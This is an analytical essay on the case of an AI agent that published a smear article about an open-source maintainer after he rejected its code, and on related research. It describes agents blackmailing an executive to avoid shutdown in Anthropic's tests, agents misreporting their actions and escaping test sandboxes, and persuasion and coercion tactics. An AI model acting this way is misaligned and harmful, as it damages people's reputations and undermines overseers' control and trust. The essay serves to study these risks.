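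The operator denied ordering the attack. The denial includes a line that the operator "did tell it what to say", but a "not" is almost certainly missing. A more serious gap is that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article came out, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also points out. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

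### The personality file

Several lines in the agent's personality file could have made it combative. Besides the instruction not to stand down, the file contains a warning not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and a heading that reads "Call things out". In context, the heading is about warning the user before a mistake, but an agent could easily apply it to a stranger. The file forbids the agent to leak private information or be an asshole, but calls everything else "fair game". An agent with these instructions might well treat a routine refusal as bullying and conclude that it has a duty to respond publicly.

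This explanation is plausible, but Shambaugh arrived at it after the event. Researchers could test it by giving the same file to many agents, rejecting their code, and counting how many attack the person who rejected it. They could then remove one line of the file at a time to see which lines affect that number.

It is also unclear who wrote the lines. The file contains an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. The agent spent time on Moltbook early on and could have picked up ideas there. But the text under "Champion Free Speech" misspells "amendment", and Shambaugh lists it among the lines that sound most like a human. The file also contains an instruction to tell the user about any change to it. Both details make it harder to believe that the line was added without the operator's knowledge.

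### How good the evidence of autonomy is

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The 75 per cent includes both the possibility that the operator made the agent's file combative and the possibility that the agent rewrote the file itself. He thinks what happened was somewhere between the two and does not estimate them separately.

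His best-known evidence is that the agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a break, with the attack coming 8 hours in. No single person works like that, so this is strong evidence against a human impostor. It is much weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who could have sent the agent one message during those hours telling it to retaliate. The timing may count slightly against such an order, because eight hours after a Tuesday evening start is early Wednesday morning, when an operator in or near that time zone would probably have been asleep. But the operator's location is not public.

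Evidence from the writing style has the same weakness. The agent's posts use straight apostrophes and many habits typical of AI text, whereas the operator's statement has curly apostrophes, spelling mistakes and a less focused argument. This suggests that the operator did not type the article, but the operator could still have asked for it.

Shambaugh also cites what happened afterwards as evidence that the agent acted on its own. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble. The article stayed online after the apology, which he takes as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. These points have some force, but a person who ordered the attack might also have stopped if the reaction scared them, and a troll would have been happy to leave the article up.

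The agent's own account deserves almost no weight. It wrote on GitHub that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, which fits the operator's story. But in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to manipulate agents that had email accounts and lasting memory, found that agents often misreported their actions. One said it had deleted a secret that was still easy to recover.

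Sceptics reply that nobody outside can check the story. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argues that we cannot call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another reader, commenting on Shambaugh's post, thought the article was too unlike the agent's other writing, and suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally. Profit is another possible motive, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists were probably responsible for the cryptocurrency.

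The records that could show whether the agent was told to attack are probably gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the machines the agent ran on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The companies whose models the agent used may still have some of its prompts.

It is still more likely than not that nobody ordered the attack. The operator's account fits the known facts, and Willison had found such behaviour plausible before the operator came forward. But Shambaugh's evidence mostly rules out a human posing as the agent, which he already considered the least likely possibility. Because very little of it rules out a one-line order, a reader could reasonably put the chance of such an order well above 20 per cent.

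Shambaugh's list also leaves out the possibility that a stranger influenced the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents carried out file commands for almost anyone who asked, if the request did not look overtly harmful. The paper concludes that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks to them most urgently, recently or forcefully. MJ Rathbun read strangers' comments on GitHub and posts on Moltbook, though there is no evidence that any of them suggested an attack.

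### Whether it matters who decided

Some people think the question of autonomy distracts from the real danger, which is people using agents to hurt others. Feenberg compares an AI system to a typewriter, which cannot bear responsibility for what someone types on it. A commenter on Shambaugh's post says she deleted a social media page after a stalker sent some 300 bots to harass her with her own personal information. Nobody has verified her story, but the harm it describes would not require a misaligned agent.

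Feenberg may be right about responsibility, but comparing an agent to a typewriter doesn't explain what causes attacks, because an agent, unlike a typewriter, can publish something while its owner is asleep. An operator can be fully to blame for an attack they didn't want, just as the owner of a badly kept dog can be to blame when it bites someone.

Shambaugh plays down the distinction because, he argues, if an agent can drift into attacking someone, a malicious person could easily produce the same behaviour on purpose. This is a good argument, but an attack that someone ordered is hardly any evidence that agents will attack unprompted.

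He is also mostly right that the distinction makes little difference to the victim. A future employer who finds the article will not care who had the idea. *The AI agent that bit back*, from HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, similarly argues that AI-generated text matters because it helps form someone's public image, whether or not a human voice lies behind it. But the distinction may still matter to victims judging how much danger they are in. Shambaugh was less afraid because he knew that an agent had written the article, and that would have been false comfort if a resentful person had ordered it.

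The distinction matters much more when choosing a remedy. A commenter on Shambaugh's post is building an agent that cannot take important actions until its user approves them. With that design, he writes, the article would have waited as a draft. This could stop many attacks that nobody ordered, if operators read the drafts. It would not stop an operator who wants the attack, and might do little about one who tells the agent "you respond, dont ask me". Preventing an agent from editing its personality file would stop it from rewriting its own character, but would not help if the operator had made the file combative to begin with.

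Forecasts also depend on the answer, because attacks that nobody ordered do not require anyone with a grudge. Their number depends partly on how often agents are refused. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 coding agents each have ten submissions turned down every week, and one refusal in 100,000 provokes an attack. That would produce about five attacks a year without any malicious operators, so even a rare reaction could matter. Rules like matplotlib's, which turn away all agents, have the awkward side effect of giving agents more refusals to react to.

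### Tests in invented companies

Laboratory tests avoid the main problem with the matplotlib case because the researchers write the instructions and know what they asked for. The best-known tests come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them harmless business goals. In the blackmail test, the model managed a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information.

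Most of the models often blackmailed the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it, so it is less surprising that a rule against being an asshole failed to restrain MJ Rathbun.

The scenario was contrived. The researchers put the threat and the secret side by side and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this, and said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages show that models from several companies would choose blackmail without being asked when under enough pressure, but they don't measure how likely an agent is to blackmail someone in ordinary use.

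One result counts against the related objection that the models may have been playing along with an obvious fiction. When Claude Opus 4 considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. But this makes progress harder to measure, because a later model that never blackmails the executive might be better behaved, or better at recognising a famous test.

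Unlike the blackmail test, the matplotlib case involved no threat to shut the agent down. Shambaugh was only in the way of its task. Anthropic had tested whether agents would harm people who were defending a company's legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a follow-up to that work, tested what agents do when the company's interests conflict with ethics and the law, and found that they would cover up fraud and violent crime. This is closer to the matplotlib case in one respect, because it shows that an agent can harm people by being too loyal to its task, without trying to protect itself. That seems to describe MJ Rathbun better than rebellion does.

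Teaching agents to object to wrongdoing might not solve this. *I must delete the evidence* points out that two tests in a 2025 study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo check whether an agent will secretly report evidence of crime to the authorities, but don't specify whether it should. Many people would want a human employee to report a serious crime. But MJ Rathbun also presented its article as exposing an injustice. An agent that is keen to expose wrongdoing but bad at recognising it could accuse many innocent people.

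### Tests on agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos* tested agents in a more realistic setting, where they handled email, chatted on Discord and dealt with several people at once. Some of the results are reassuring. A researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system notice on a simulated version of Moltbook. The notice contained hidden instructions for other agents to spread disinformation, but the agent decoded them and refused. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when repeatedly assured that it was a harmless exercise.

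Other agents caused harm under pressure. One refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email thread. Another published researchers' names without their consent. A researcher then played on its apparent guilt until it agreed to delete its memories and eventually to leave the server. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. Such an agent might apologise as readily as MJ Rathbun did, and its apology would be weak evidence of how it would behave next time.

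The episode closest to an unprompted accusation was mild. A researcher had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. After their owner reminded them to check their email, the agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Although nobody had asked them to discuss the researcher, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was manipulating them both. Mira accepted this and decided to stop carrying out the researcher's file requests.

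Doug's suspicion was reasonable, and the paper treats the exchange as a useful defence. But the agents passed on a damaging judgement about a particular person and acted on it without hearing her side. In another test, the same two agents reinforced each other's faulty reasoning about who their owner was. A false accusation could presumably spread between agents in the same way.

The researchers describe their experiments as simple case studies and warn that a failed attempt does not prove an attack is impossible. They were also trying to make the agents misbehave, so the study is better evidence of what people can persuade agents to do than of what agents do when left alone.

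### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

The closest known parallel to the matplotlib case came a month later. An agent called Tom, using the account TomWikiAssist, wrote and edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's volunteer editors identified it as an AI agent in early March 2026. They blocked it indefinitely for running automated scripts without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned*.

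Tom then wrote several blog posts complaining about the block, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Tom said that it had chosen its own subjects and cited verifiable sources, and that editors had interrogated it about whether it was "real enough" to have made those choices. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Tom objected to questions about who controlled it and called out an editor for posting a specially crafted prompt on a Wikipedia talk page. Tom also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

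Tom's response was milder than MJ Rathbun's. It is unclear from the reports whether Tom named the editor, and a reputational attack needs an identifiable target. Tom followed its own rule of waiting 48 hours before publishing, and it conceded that the block was "Fair" because it had not applied for approval. Filing a complaint is also a normal way to settle a dispute on Wikipedia. There is no sign in the reports that Tom searched for personal information about the editors or invented motives for them.

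It is also unclear whether Tom acted unprompted. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that Tom's operator, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. Jacobs gave his name and had less reason to hide his part than an anonymous operator would, but even he did not seem sure. Operators who give their agents dozens of casual suggestions may not remember which one led to a particular post.

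Tom and MJ Rathbun both had blogs, and both were refused partly because they were AI agents. Agents without a place to publish may produce similar complaints that nobody sees. Two cases are too few to show how common the reaction is, and journalists are more likely to report on an agent that reacts angrily to a refusal than on one that accepts it.

### Commercial models and open models

The evidence does not show whether agents are becoming more or less likely to attack people unprompted. The trend may also differ between commercial models, which companies run on their own servers with safeguards, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. It is not known which kind of model wrote the article in the matplotlib case, because the operator switched between models and has not said which one wrote it.

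Commercial models may improve, because their developers know about the blackmail tests, can train against the behaviour, and can correct a model that many people are already using. But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that these companies do not yet have full control of their agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents broke out of their isolated test environments and turned a service into an unauthorised message board. OpenAI described their conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident began in cybersecurity tests, so it is only indirect evidence about smears.

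Some apparent signs of good behaviour are also misleading. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation, and he credited the companies' self-regulation. Two commenters said instead that Claude refused because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. A Wikipedia editor tried a similar trick on Tom, and it failed.

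There is less reason to expect improvement in open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, blackmailed the executive about as often as the closed model GPT-4.1 did in a 2025 test, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. If a developer releases a better-behaved version, operators can keep using the old one or remove the new one's safeguards.

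## Do more capable models make accusations more believable?

The only direct evidence of how readers reacted to the agent's article about Shambaugh is his rough estimate that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the article. This is weak evidence that the article changed anyone's mind, because there is no comparison with similar people who hadn't read it. People who already liked AI agents, or who had a grievance against some project's maintainers, may have been the most likely to share the link and comment on it.

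People can take the agent's side without believing its accusations. Under Shambaugh's second post, a commenter named John wrote that rejecting the code because of its performance would have avoided the whole drama, and that he considered such agents victims. John could read Shambaugh's account, and he objected to how Shambaugh had handled the request, but he did not repeat the agent's claims about ego or fear of competition. A count of comments supporting the agent would include his, even though he gave no sign of believing the smear.

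The pattern with direct links is still what we would expect if people judge a dispute by whichever side they hear. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), the psychologists Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave people one party's arguments in a legal dispute. They leaned towards that party even though they knew the other side's case was missing, and they were more confident than people who had heard both sides. Someone who follows a link to an accusation is in a similar position. But a clumsy human accuser would have the same advantage, so this does not show that people would believe a more capable model more often.

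### Single written messages

Persuasion experiments are better evidence on that question. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest. Most use a 100-point scale to measure how much people agree with a policy. The effect of a message is the difference in average agreement between people who received it and a control group.

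In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 short messages about American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 US adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but each doubling in size added only the same amount, about 0.9 points. The leading models tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

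The likely reason is that a short persuasive message is fairly easy to write. The researchers scored the messages for whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. After they controlled for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasiveness, and the leading models already had full marks. Emotional language, moral language, length and readability did not reliably predict how persuasive a message was. These results suggest that polish matters less than Shambaugh thought when he attributed the article's success partly to its being well crafted and emotionally compelling.

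The models in this experiment wrote general arguments about public policy, whereas MJ Rathbun based its article on research into one man's record. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that better prose will make accusations much more believable. But a more capable agent might also find more damaging facts, or arrange true ones more misleadingly, and the experiment tested neither ability.

### Conversations

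Models seem to persuade people more in conversation than through a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that interaction with an AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message, but the *Levers* result is safer to rely on because its sample was very large.

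Model size again mattered less than one might expect. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in later training but not in size were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore run a persuasive agent without access to the most capable models.

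Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Giving people facts and evidence worked much better. Models told to do this were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The models were less accurate when they gave more information. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to give information and 78 per cent of the time when given other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that makes many claims quickly probably just gets more of them wrong.

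This trade-off matters more for an accusation than for a chat about policy, because the target of a smear can reply and easily use an obvious error to discredit the rest of it. Nobody was there to contradict the model in the experiments, so the style that persuaded people most there might be risky for an agent making accusations.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI models moved people's views by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

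The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI was still more persuasive. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

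This suggests that the AI won mainly by making more claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when researchers slowed it down. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

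In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for it. Those who talked to the AI gave on average 21 pence more than people who had talked about something neutral, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

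An AI that is good at changing people's opinions may not be as good at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already did.

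If accusations work the same way, an agent could do harm without convincing any neutral reader. It could find people who already dislike the target or the target's project and persuade them to complain to the target's employer. The experiments tested petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament, so this is only a guess about how people would act against a person.

### What it costs to persuade someone

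*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would cost to change one voter's view with a chatbot. Across two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. This result is less impressive for AI than the one against debaters, but the study used older models and compared chatbots with videos rather than with people typing.

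The researchers then tried to attract people to a chatbot on the open internet. They spent about $200 on ads on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot, or $3.68 per conversation. If one conversation in 20 changes someone's view, as the survey experiments suggested, each changed view costs about $74. Recruiting people through a paid survey site lowered this to $48. The researchers estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter.

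The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in real life, but that an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent, the lowest estimate given by the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

Running the model cost about 5 cents of the $3.68, and almost all the rest was spent on getting someone to talk to it, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total. This fits the argument that attention is the scarce input, although an accusation that appears when somebody searches for the target's name reaches its most important readers for free.

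### From policies to people

An accusation against a stranger differs from these experiments in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

The researchers paid participants, who usually had to read the message or talk to the AI for several minutes. Someone who comes across an accusation in ordinary life can stop after one sentence. Chen and colleagues consulted experts who expected most of an advertisement's effect to disappear outside a survey. If a written accusation lost the same share of its effect, a 7-point effect among paid participants would shrink to about 1 point among ordinary readers.

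An accusation is also usually an article or a post, so the large persuasive effects of conversation mostly don't apply to it, but they could apply to the argument that follows. MJ Rathbun answered people on GitHub, and a more capable agent could reply to every doubter within seconds with a dozen more claims, and keep arguing for as long as anyone will listen. This is probably the clearest way the newer results could make accusations more believable. Telling readers they are talking to an AI might not help them much. In the first of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was just as persuasive when it called itself an AI as when it claimed to be human.

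An accusation could also persuade people more than the experiments suggest, because people know nothing about most strangers, whereas they have usually heard a good deal about immigration or the minimum wage before a researcher asks them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models' lead over human debaters was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. It is reasonable to expect a first piece of information about an unknown person to count for more than a tenth argument about immigration.

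Research on named politicians is closer to the case of an accusation. Scientific American describes a study in which more than 2,000 US adults talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. Most of these voters must already have had firm opinions of both candidates, so the result probably understates how much the same technique could change their opinion of somebody they had never heard of.

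People also tend to give bad information more weight than good. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed research on many subjects, including how people form impressions of each other, and found this pattern almost everywhere. One common explanation is that bad behaviour is more informative. Because even thieves are honest most of the time but honest people seldom steal, one theft can outweigh years of honest behaviour. A credible accusation against a volunteer could likewise outweigh years of useful work, though readers may well dismiss an anonymous agent's claim without considering it.

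None of these experiments measured how a false accusation affects opinions of a private person, so the evidence supports only a rough judgement. More capable models will probably make a single written accusation slightly more believable, mainly by finding better material for it. They could make a much bigger difference when readers argue with the agent, but few readers are likely to do that for nine minutes unless they are paid.

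### What remains after a correction

A correction can change what people believe without repairing their opinion of the target. The political scientist Emily Thorson calls this lingering effect a "belief echo". *Belief Echoes* (2016) describes experiments in which people read a damaging claim about a political candidate and then a correction. Many accepted that the claim was false but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen it, even when the correction followed immediately.

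Thorson suggests two explanations. The first is that the accusation creates a bad feeling, and the correction removes the belief but not all of the feeling. The second is that a reader may accept that the claim is false but reason that a person who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. Thorson found this second kind of echo mainly where the claim fitted what people already thought, for example because the candidate belonged to the other party.

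Belief echoes weaken the argument that a good reply can undo a smear. Shambaugh may be right that his reply shaped how most people understood the affair, but some of those people may still like him a little less because of the article. Party loyalty did not affect how people saw him, but their attitudes to AI could have played a similar part. Someone who thinks maintainers treat AI agents unfairly might accept that the article was wrong about his motives but still suspect him of something.

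However, Thorson measured the echoes soon after they formed, and the AI's effects faded in Hackenburg's experiments, which suggests that many echoes may not last. Fading protects the accused person less if the accuser's article stays online. An employer who finds it two years later reads it for the first time, shortly before making a decision, and may never see the correction.

Any accusation that readers take seriously for a moment might be enough to produce a belief echo. If so, better AI would mainly affect how many people have to live with one, which depends more on the number of accusations than on how well a model writes them.

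### How developers treat persuasion

AI companies disagree about whether to track persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, listed persuasion beside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion largely because people thought its messages sounded persuasive, which is a poor guide to whether the messages change anyone's mind.

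OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas in which new abilities could create severe harm. The company justified the change partly by saying that it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support the ban, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz objects that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, and that the framework no longer lists it even for further research. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

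Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a critical capability level, a point at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company added this level because AI is becoming part of everyday life and it wants to know whether people can misuse AI in this way.

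Google DeepMind (2026) called its harmful manipulation category "exploratory" in March, but kept it in the version of its Frontier Safety Framework published that April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for single messages, where bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, than for conversations, where AI has since beaten world-champion debaters. But neither company designed its policy to address smears. OpenAI's stated reason is about political views, and the attack on Shambaugh had no obvious political aim. A threshold of severe harm also works poorly for personal attacks, because each one may hurt only one person, even if there are many.

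Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. An agent that smears someone when nobody asked it to is misaligned, so it does not fit neatly under misuse. The study the company published in March 2026 comes closer to the problem. It measured how often a model tries to manipulate people as well as how well it succeeds, and in one condition the researchers did not explicitly steer the model towards manipulation. The matplotlib case raised the question of whether an agent will manipulate people without being told to, which a test of persuasive skill alone would not measure.

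## Pressure on one person who holds a decision

Blackmail needs no public audience, so the difficulty of persuading large numbers of people does little to protect a gatekeeper from it. An editor or a maintainer may give in to an accusation they know is false because they fear that one relative would believe it.

### When giving in looks cheaper

A person can have reason to give in to a threat even when they are 95 per cent sure that nothing will come of it. In a simple model, the target gives in when the expected loss from refusing exceeds the cost of giving in. The expected loss is the damage the target fears multiplied by the chance that the attacker carries out the threat and causes that damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the damage would be $20,000 and giving in would cost $500. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected loss is $400, so the target refuses. At a 5 per cent chance,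 it is $1,000, so the target gives in.

A target responds to how likely they think a threat is to be carried out, which can be far from the true likelihood. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studied bulk emails that threatened to send compromising pictures or videos of the recipient to the recipient's contacts. Some quoted the recipient's password, probably from an old data breach. The senders had no such material, but they collected about 2,300 payments worth at least $1.3 million in 11 months. Nobody knows what share of recipients paid.

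A real secret makes a threat stronger because the target cannot honestly deny it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a criminal group that stole sensitive legal records from law firms. A few very large payments, resulting mainly from that campaign, raised the average payment among Coveware's clients to about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000.

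Fabricated images let a blackmailer threaten people who have no secret, and the images need not be sophisticated. Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) examined reports of child sextortion, in which someone threatens to expose sexual images of a child who refuses a demand. Among the reports that explained where the images came from, 11 per cent involved fakes. Most of the fakes were nude photographs of somebody else, which the blackmailer threatened to send with a picture of the child's face.

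Known attacks also make later threats more believable. A maintainer who has read about MJ Rathbun has some reason to take another agent's threat seriously, even if that agent has never attacked anyone.

The most worrying part of the model may be that a gatekeeper can give in at little personal risk. A maintainer can merge a small change in minutes, and if the code is bad, most of the harm falls on its users, who can number in the millions. A judge who changed a ruling under threat would risk a career, so the same threat would be less likely to work.

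### The promise to stop

An agent that wants to coerce someone must convince the target that it will attack if the target refuses and hold back if the target obeys. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that coercion between states often fails because the target doesn't believe that obeying will prevent the attack. In the model, if refusing carries a 5 per cent chance of a damaging attack and giving in still leaves a 3 per cent chance, giving in saves the target only $400 in expected losses. Giving in costs $500, so the target should refuse.

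Pauly finds that the steps a coercer takes to strengthen a threat tend to weaken the promise not to punish a target who complies. A person with a hundred agents can make a frightening threat, but the target has to wonder whether all hundred will stop. Pauly also describes coercers who lose control of allies who can punish the target themselves, and coercers who demand more after learning something from a concession. Similarly, a second AI agent might find the same secret as the first, and a later session of the first might have no record of the bargain.

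MJ Rathbun published its article without offering Shambaugh a bargain and left it up after apologising, so he had no reason to think that merging the code would get the article removed. A more calculating agent would keep the accusation private and threaten to publish it unless its demand was met, as models did in Anthropic's blackmail tests. An agent that only wants its code accepted might find it easier to keep a promise not to publish than a blackmailer who can always use more money, at least until it submits its next change.

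Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how much it matters whether victims believe the attacker's promise. Pauly recounts that the WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim, but a week later only about 300 victims, just over 0.1 per cent, had paid. He attributes this to doubt that the attackers would restore the files, though some victims presumably had copies or could do without them.

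Victims can also trust a coercer that doesn't keep its promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that the credibility of a promise to stop depends partly on the coercer's reputation for restraint. Many advisers once recommended paying the ransomware gang LockBit because it seemed to have a financial interest in keeping its word. After police took the gang down in February 2024, it emerged that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete.

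Victims now seem more sceptical of criminals' promises to delete stolen data. Among Coveware's clients who faced only a threat to leak such data, 15 per cent paid in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the 19 per cent that TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports for the third quarter of 2025. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of victims paid when attackers had locked their files. Victims can test whether a key unlocks a file, but they can never confirm that a criminal has deleted every copy of their data. This difference explains only part of the gap, because locked files also stop people working and the two companies drew on different groups of victims.

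### How people respond to threats and harassment

An individual facing a first threat may respond differently from a company with lawyers and hired negotiators. Most of the data on individuals comes from sextortion of young people, who are easier to frighten than most gatekeepers. In Thorn's *Sextortion Survey Insights* (2018), 62 per cent of nearly 2,100 teenage and young adult victims said they had complied with demands, and the threats continued for 64 per cent of those who complied.

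Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) found more resistance, with 43 per cent of victims saying they had met none of the listed demands. The two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so they do not show a trend. In the later survey, 8 per cent of victims who knew the blackmailer only online knew of a threat being carried out, compared with 33 per cent of those who knew the blackmailer in person. Blackmailers known only online may therefore bluff most of the time, but some victims would not have known that a threat had been carried out, and others may have prevented it by complying.

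Blackmailers try to keep the victim from making this kind of calculation. Thorn and NCMEC found that in 38 per cent of the sextortion reports with chat logs, blackmailers claimed that exposure would ruin the victim's life or made similar exaggerations, often in identical words. Some set deadlines or demanded constant replies, which left victims little time to ask for help. Others name the relatives and coworkers who would receive the images, according to *Online sextortion*. An agent that had researched its targets could write each one a more personal version of the same script.

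Harassment can change what people do even without a specific demand. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), 45 per cent of surveyed women working in journalism and the media censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and almost 22 per cent did so in their work. Global Issues' *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI* (2026) reports that the survey had 641 participants from 119 countries, including activists as well as journalists.

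These figures are self-reported, and people who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer. Still, the difference between the two percentages suggests that journalists are readier to give up social media, which is often optional, than to change the work they are paid for. A volunteer maintainer's whole job is optional, so they may be readier to give it up.

### The XZ Utils case

The best-documented campaign of pressure on a software maintainer targeted Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. XZ Utils is free compression software found in many Linux systems. The campaign involved no threats and, as far as anyone knows, no AI. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates it from October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless change. Tan later sent useful ones, which Collin accepted.

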